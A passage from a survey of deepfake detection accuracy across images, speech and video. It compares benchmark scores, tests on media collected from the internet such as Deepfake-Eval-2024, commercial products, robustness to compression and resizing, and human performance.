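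The experiment doesn't fully support the first point. The linear classifier was trained on fakes, and a general encoder may well preserve real traces of generation that the classifier can use. A simple method can also succeed because a task is easy in practice, so its success doesn't prove that a benchmark is unrealistic. Showing that requires a test on circulated media, such as *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), where the AUC of open-source video detectors fell by half.

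The simple classifier's scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best across all layers and two kinds of linear classifier on the test data. A developer would have to choose the layer and classifier without seeing those results. On Celeb-DF++, the better kind of classifier scored 0.797 at layer 6 but only 0.483 at layer 11. Frozen encoders also do less well in some other tests. In the 17-dataset comparison by Collins and colleagues, a classifier on frozen DINOv3 features averaged 0.708. Training just 0.03 percent of the encoder's weights on fakes raised the average to 0.913.

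### Still images: from GANs to diffusion models

Detectors of wholly generated images went through the same cycle when the technology changed. Early image generators were mostly generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2020), Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained a detector on images from a single GAN, and it also recognised images from many others.

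The reservation proved justified when diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, arrived. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that a detector trained on GAN images classified most diffusion images as real, because it had learned to detect GAN traces and treated any image without them as genuine. Their alternative, UnivFD, left CLIP frozen and added either a linear classifier or a comparison with the nearest labelled examples, much like the later audit. It transferred considerably better to diffusion models.

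Li, Xu and Chen (2026), in *VIGIL*, trained detectors on 20,000 real face images and 20,000 fakes from one GAN, one early diffusion model and one face-swap tool. They then tested the detectors at successive levels, each less like the training images than the last. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly, averaged over the sources at each level. DDA is the best earlier detector in the comparison. VIGIL is a language model that can process images. It chooses parts of a face to inspect and then receives separate measurements of each part.

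| Test images | UnivFD | DDA | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training generators, new people | 77.4 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| New generators of related types | 86.0 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Other types, including commercial and video generators | 78.6 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| Local edits and restorations of real faces | 62.8 | 81.0 | 89.5 |
| Social media and other datasets collected in the wild | 75.6 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

Both newer detectors lost only a few points on generators of a completely different type. Local edits caused a larger drop, probably because most of the picture is still a real photograph, so a small altered area has little effect on whole-image features. Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage in examining parts of an image. Across nine generators, including GANs and diffusion models, a detector that compared small patches had a mean AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.901 for one that used whole-image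 features from the same encoder.

### Speech

ASVspoof, a series of contests for detecting fake speech, grew out of attempts to protect systems that recognise people by voice. The 2019 edition included a test for synthetic and converted speech, with 7,355 real and 63,882 fake recordings, on which the best single system had an EER of 4.04 percent. Later editions deliberately used more varied material. ASVspoof 2021 added telephone transmission and a separate deepfake track with compressed audio from additional sources. The best EER on the deepfake track was just under 16 percent. ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, used crowdsourced voices and included fakes altered specifically to fool detectors. Like the AI Index charts, the error rates of the three editions do not form a trend line, because each edition changed the test.

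Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, tested detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 on real and fake recordings of 58 politicians and other public figures that they had collected from the internet. Performance worsened by up to one thousand percent, and some detectors did little better than guessing. The voices, microphones, background noise and generators all differed from those in the training data, so the result doesn't isolate a cause of the decline.

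In their audit, Pagon and colleagues varied the generator more systematically. Their linear classifier, on a frozen speech encoder called XLS-R, had an EER of 4.78 percent on ASVspoof 2019, close to the best single system. They then ran identically trained classifiers on English recordings from 84 speech generators in MLAAD, a newer collection. The best one flagged 88.84 percent of the fakes on average and 93.1 percent for the median generator. It caught every fake from several generators but only 52.0 percent of those from Microsoft's VibeVoice, 48.2 percent from Kyutai's system and 39.2 percent from Deepgram's.

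Training data from 2019 still helps against many newer voices, but someone trying to avoid detection can pick a generator that the classifier misses. The average measures only recall, because the test included no real recordings, so a program that labelled every recording fake would have scored 100 percent.

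## Accuracy on media from the internet, and how people compare, 2020 to 2026

Researchers made most of the fakes in the tests so far, so they knew which items were fake. For media from the internet, someone has to determine afterwards which items are fake, and any that nobody can classify are left out of the test. Such datasets are therefore small and rare. Facebook never released its internet clips from 2020.

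*WildDeepfake* (2020), by Zi, Chang and colleagues, is an early public collection of 3,805 real and 3,509 fake face sequences from internet videos. Even ADDNet, the detector they designed for it, labelled only about 76 percent correctly after training on the collection, while detectors at the time exceeded 95 percent on FaceForensics++. The videos are older than today's diffusion models, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well detectors identify current fakes.

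### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* is newer and covers video, audio and images. It comes from TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that ran a free detection website. Journalists and fact-checkers used the site from April 2024, and the general public from September. They submitted media they suspected of being fake, and the team added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The final collection has 2,036 videos, 1,981 audio files and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The team kept only images and videos with realistic faces.

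Seven people labelled the items, three experienced and four research interns. They looked for the original with reverse image searches, read fact-checkers' reports and compared clips with full-length recordings. If that failed, they relied on visible flaws, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or misspelled text, and labelled an image fake if it had at least three. They left out items that remained unclear.

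Speech was harder, because a skilled impersonator can be impossible to tell from a cloned voice. If the team found no source for a recording, they called it fake only when something about it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

The team then ran nine open-source detectors as published. Next, they fine-tuned each one (trained it further) on 60 percent of the collection and tested it on the other 40 percent. UnivFD is the CLIP-based image detector by Ojha, Li and Lee.

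| Medium | Detector | AUC, original test sets | AUC, circulated media | AUC, fine-tuned | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 53% |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 84% |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 86% |
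| Image | UnivFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 63% |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 61% |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 69% |

The abstract gives the average fall in AUC as 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. The audio and image figures match the table, but the table shows the average AUC for video falling from 0.927 to 0.547, a drop of 41 percent. The May 2025 revision still gives 50 percent for video.

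Percentage drops in AUC also understate the failure, because an AUC of 0.5 is chance. A perfect detector that loses half its AUC does no better than guessing. The video detectors lost 89 percent of their advantage over guessing (the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5), the image detectors 92 percent and the audio detectors 97 percent. P3 flagged every piece of audio as fake, and UnivFD flagged nearly every image.

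Fine-tuning helped the audio detectors most, which suggests that unfamiliar data caused much of their failure. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the collection keeps near-copies, such as different crops of one video, and some may be in both the training and test sets. Fine-tuned UnivFD classified every image as fake, so its 63 percent accuracy is the share of fakes in the test set. The training settings were probably to blame, since *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* reports 81 percent for the same approach after better tuning.

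Before fine-tuning, detectors were 31 percent less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces. The fine-tuned audio detectors were about 18 percent less accurate on clips with background music, and they missed many more of the fakes among those clips. This is a serious weakness because music is often added to deepfakes.

### Commercial detectors and the limits of the test

The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org, among them Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. Contracts kept the individual results anonymous. The December 2024 versions of the best models correctly labelled 78 percent of videos, 89 percent of audio and 82 percent of images. Always choosing the more common label would score about 53, 59 and 61 percent. When the best image model flagged an image as fake, it was right 99 percent of the time, but it missed 29 percent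 of the fakes.

These figures are better evidence of real-world performance than any in-dataset score, but the way the team built the collection distorts them in both directions. Users sent in media they could not judge themselves, so the real items and the fakes are probably both harder than average. A detector that scans ordinary uploads might label a larger share correctly, although far fewer of those uploads would be fake, which lowers precision. However, the hardest fakes may be missing from the collection, because a fake with no traceable original and no visible flaw would probably have been left out as unclear or labeled as real.

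Two further choices favour the detectors. The team left a file out of a detector's score if the detector could not process it, for instance because it found no face. The team also used the commercial audio detectors to help label some of the audio, then scored them against those labels. The 89 percent for audio is therefore the least reliable of the three results. The same problem affects the fine-tuned audio detectors, which were trained on those labels.

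### Tests in 2026

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector on the same collection. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells the detector, so they have an interest in the result. The April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on 814 of the videos. The best commercial models of 2024 had scored 0.90 and 0.79.

The gap has narrowed considerably since the open-source detectors scored at most 0.56 on images and 0.63 on video. The improvement over the commercial models of 2024 is small. The older image score lies within the 95 percent confidence interval of the new one, and the older video score falls just below the interval for the new video score. At its default threshold, BitMind's detector labelled 73.0 percent of the videos correctly, compared with 78 percent in 2024. It caught 58 percent of the fake videos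 and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the real ones. With false alarms held to 1 percent, it caught 58 percent of the fake images but only 24 percent of the fake videos.

BitMind trains on a large collection it continually gathers from the internet, and *Deepfake-Eval-2024* has been public since 2025. Miyachi and Uys checked several other benchmarks for overlap with the training data but report no check for this one.

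They also measured how much retraining helps against new generators. On output from generators not in its training data, the November 2025 version had an AUC of 0.842 for images and 0.864 for videos. The April version, trained on other output from the same generators, scored 0.902 and 0.936. The design may also have changed between versions, so the new training data may not explain the whole gain.

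Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) compared named products in *VendorBench-100*. They work at universities in Portugal and India, and their paper has no statement on funding or conflicts of interest. They chose 100 difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real, including face swaps, stills from generated videos and real photographs with small AI edits. Most are no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The team tested five commercial services, 24 open-source detectors and seven general AI models that can read images, all at a threshold of 0.5. The table shows nine of these 36 detectors.

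| Detector | Type | AUC | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.979 | 98.7% | 3 of 21 | 96.0% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.890 | 83.5% | 2 of 21 | 85.0% |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.923 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 49.0% |
| Hive | Commercial | 0.900 | 30.4% | 0 of 21 | 45.0% |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 0.702 | 25.3% | 0 of 21 | 41.0% |
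| Claude Opus 4.8 | General AI model | 0.791 | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 49.0% |
| Gemini | General AI model | 0.700 | 51.9% | 1 of 21 | 61.0% |
| DRCT | Open-source | 0.866 | 35.4% | 2 of 21 | 47.0% |
| GenD | Open-source | 0.597 | 24.1% | 6 of 21 | 34.0% |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well the detectors worked on these images. Calling every image fake would be 79 percent accurate, and only three of the 36 detectors did better. One of those three, an open-source detector, flagged 19 of the 21 real images as fake.

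TruthScan and Hive generally scored fakes higher than real images, but they missed about two thirds of the fakes because they scored most of them below 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more, but customers would have had to know what it was. GenD's result is striking because a DINOv3 version of it did well on unfamiliar datasets in the comparison by Collins and colleagues. But GenD was built for faces, and some of these images show altered scenes.

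The test is too small to show which product is best. Neural Defend wrongly flagged three of only 21 real images, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 3 to 36 percent. The images were also deliberately hard, so the results show where detectors fail but don't measure how often they would fail in ordinary use. Still, differences as large as those between Neural Defend and Sightengine are unlikely to be due to chance, and a buyer can't assume that a commercial detector will work well.

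### Recompression, resizing and deliberate changes

In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 images, some recompressed or reduced in size. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60. Despite the title, the fakes were face swaps made for the test from standard photo collections. Miyachi and Uys later ran BitMind's detector on the same benchmark and compared its AUC with the published scores.

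| Detector | Original | Recompressed | Reduced in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMind | 0.936 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Self-blended images | 0.857 | 0.747 | 0.361 |
| CADDM | 0.690 | 0.626 | 0.594 |
| MAT | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.828 |

Recompression lowered the first three detectors' scores by 0.06 to 0.11, and resizing lowered them by 0.10 to 0.50. The detector trained on self-blended images lost the most, probably because it relies on fine seams that disappear when an image shrinks. On the smaller images, it ranked real faces above fake ones more than half the time. MAT, an older detector, improved after both recompression and resizing.

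*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to find detectors that could cope with such damage. The 337 participants prepared for face images with unknown combinations of noise, blur, compression and other damage. The final test had 1,000 images, half of them fake, and teams had 24 hours and a single attempt. The organisers then ran the leading entries on another 1,000 images, which included one more manipulation method and two more kinds of damage.

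The winner's AUC was 0.922 on the first set and 0.917 on the second. LOGER, the five-model detector from the previous section, came second with 0.890 and 0.882. Other teams' scores fell more between the two sets. The seventh-placed entry dropped from 0.842 to 0.762, and the team from Ant International dropped from 0.923 to 0.869. An open-source detector that Ant International published in connection with the contest scored only 0.750 in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues. Training on damaged images evidently helps, but the contest results don't show how much the damage reduced accuracy, because they include no scores on undamaged versions of the same images.

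People can also alter fakes to mislead detectors. When Miyachi and Uys tested this, the AUC of BitMind's detector fell from 0.969 on unaltered images to 0.821 with medium-strength alterations and 0.695 with the strongest. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the share of fakes it caught fell from 71 to 11 percent. The alterations were designed to fool other detectors, so an attack aimed at BitMind's could reduce its accuracy further.

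### How well people do

People do better than the observers in the FaceForensics++ study when they watch video and pool their judgments. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds* (Groh et al., 2022) compared 15,016 online participants with Seferbekov's winning model from the 2020 challenge. In one experiment, the model correctly labelled 80 percent of a set of challenge clips. The averaged answers of paid participants were correct for 74 percent of the clips, and those of people who had found the website on their own were correct for 80 percent.

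People and the model made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. Participants who saw the model's prediction did better than either people or the model alone, but a wrong prediction often led them to a worse answer. A newsroom that gives its staff a detector would probably see both effects.

Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people recognised 55.54 percent of fakes on average. Ceartas' *Measuring Deepfake Detection Accuracy* (2025), a company's summary, gives the same average, with 62 percent for audio, 57 percent for video and 53 percent for images.

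The summary describes this as close to chance, which is a little too harsh. It also reports that people recognised 68.08 percent of real items, so they mistook only about 32 percent for fakes. If both rates held for a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, people would label about 62 percent correctly. Training, feedback and help from AI can raise the share of fakes that people catch, which Diel and colleagues found averaged about 65 percent in experiments that tried such methods.

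*Deepfake-Eval-2024* uses a much higher estimate for people, at least 90 percent accuracy for forensic analysts, as a target that no commercial detector reached. The estimate comes from a check of the dataset's labels, not a test of analysts. The leader of the labelling team rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label for 6.6 percent of videos, 7.9 percent of audio and 9 percent of images. Subtracting these rates from 100 percent leaves at least 90 percent for each type of media.

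Agreement between analysts does not prove accuracy, since two people who follow the same rules can make the same mistake. Most disagreements were about whether an item was clear enough to label, and one person said "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1 percent of videos. More importantly, the analysts could search for the original, read fact-checkers' reports and, for audio, consult commercial detectors, while the detectors being compared with them had only the file. A fair comparison would give analysts only the file, or give a detector the same access to sources.
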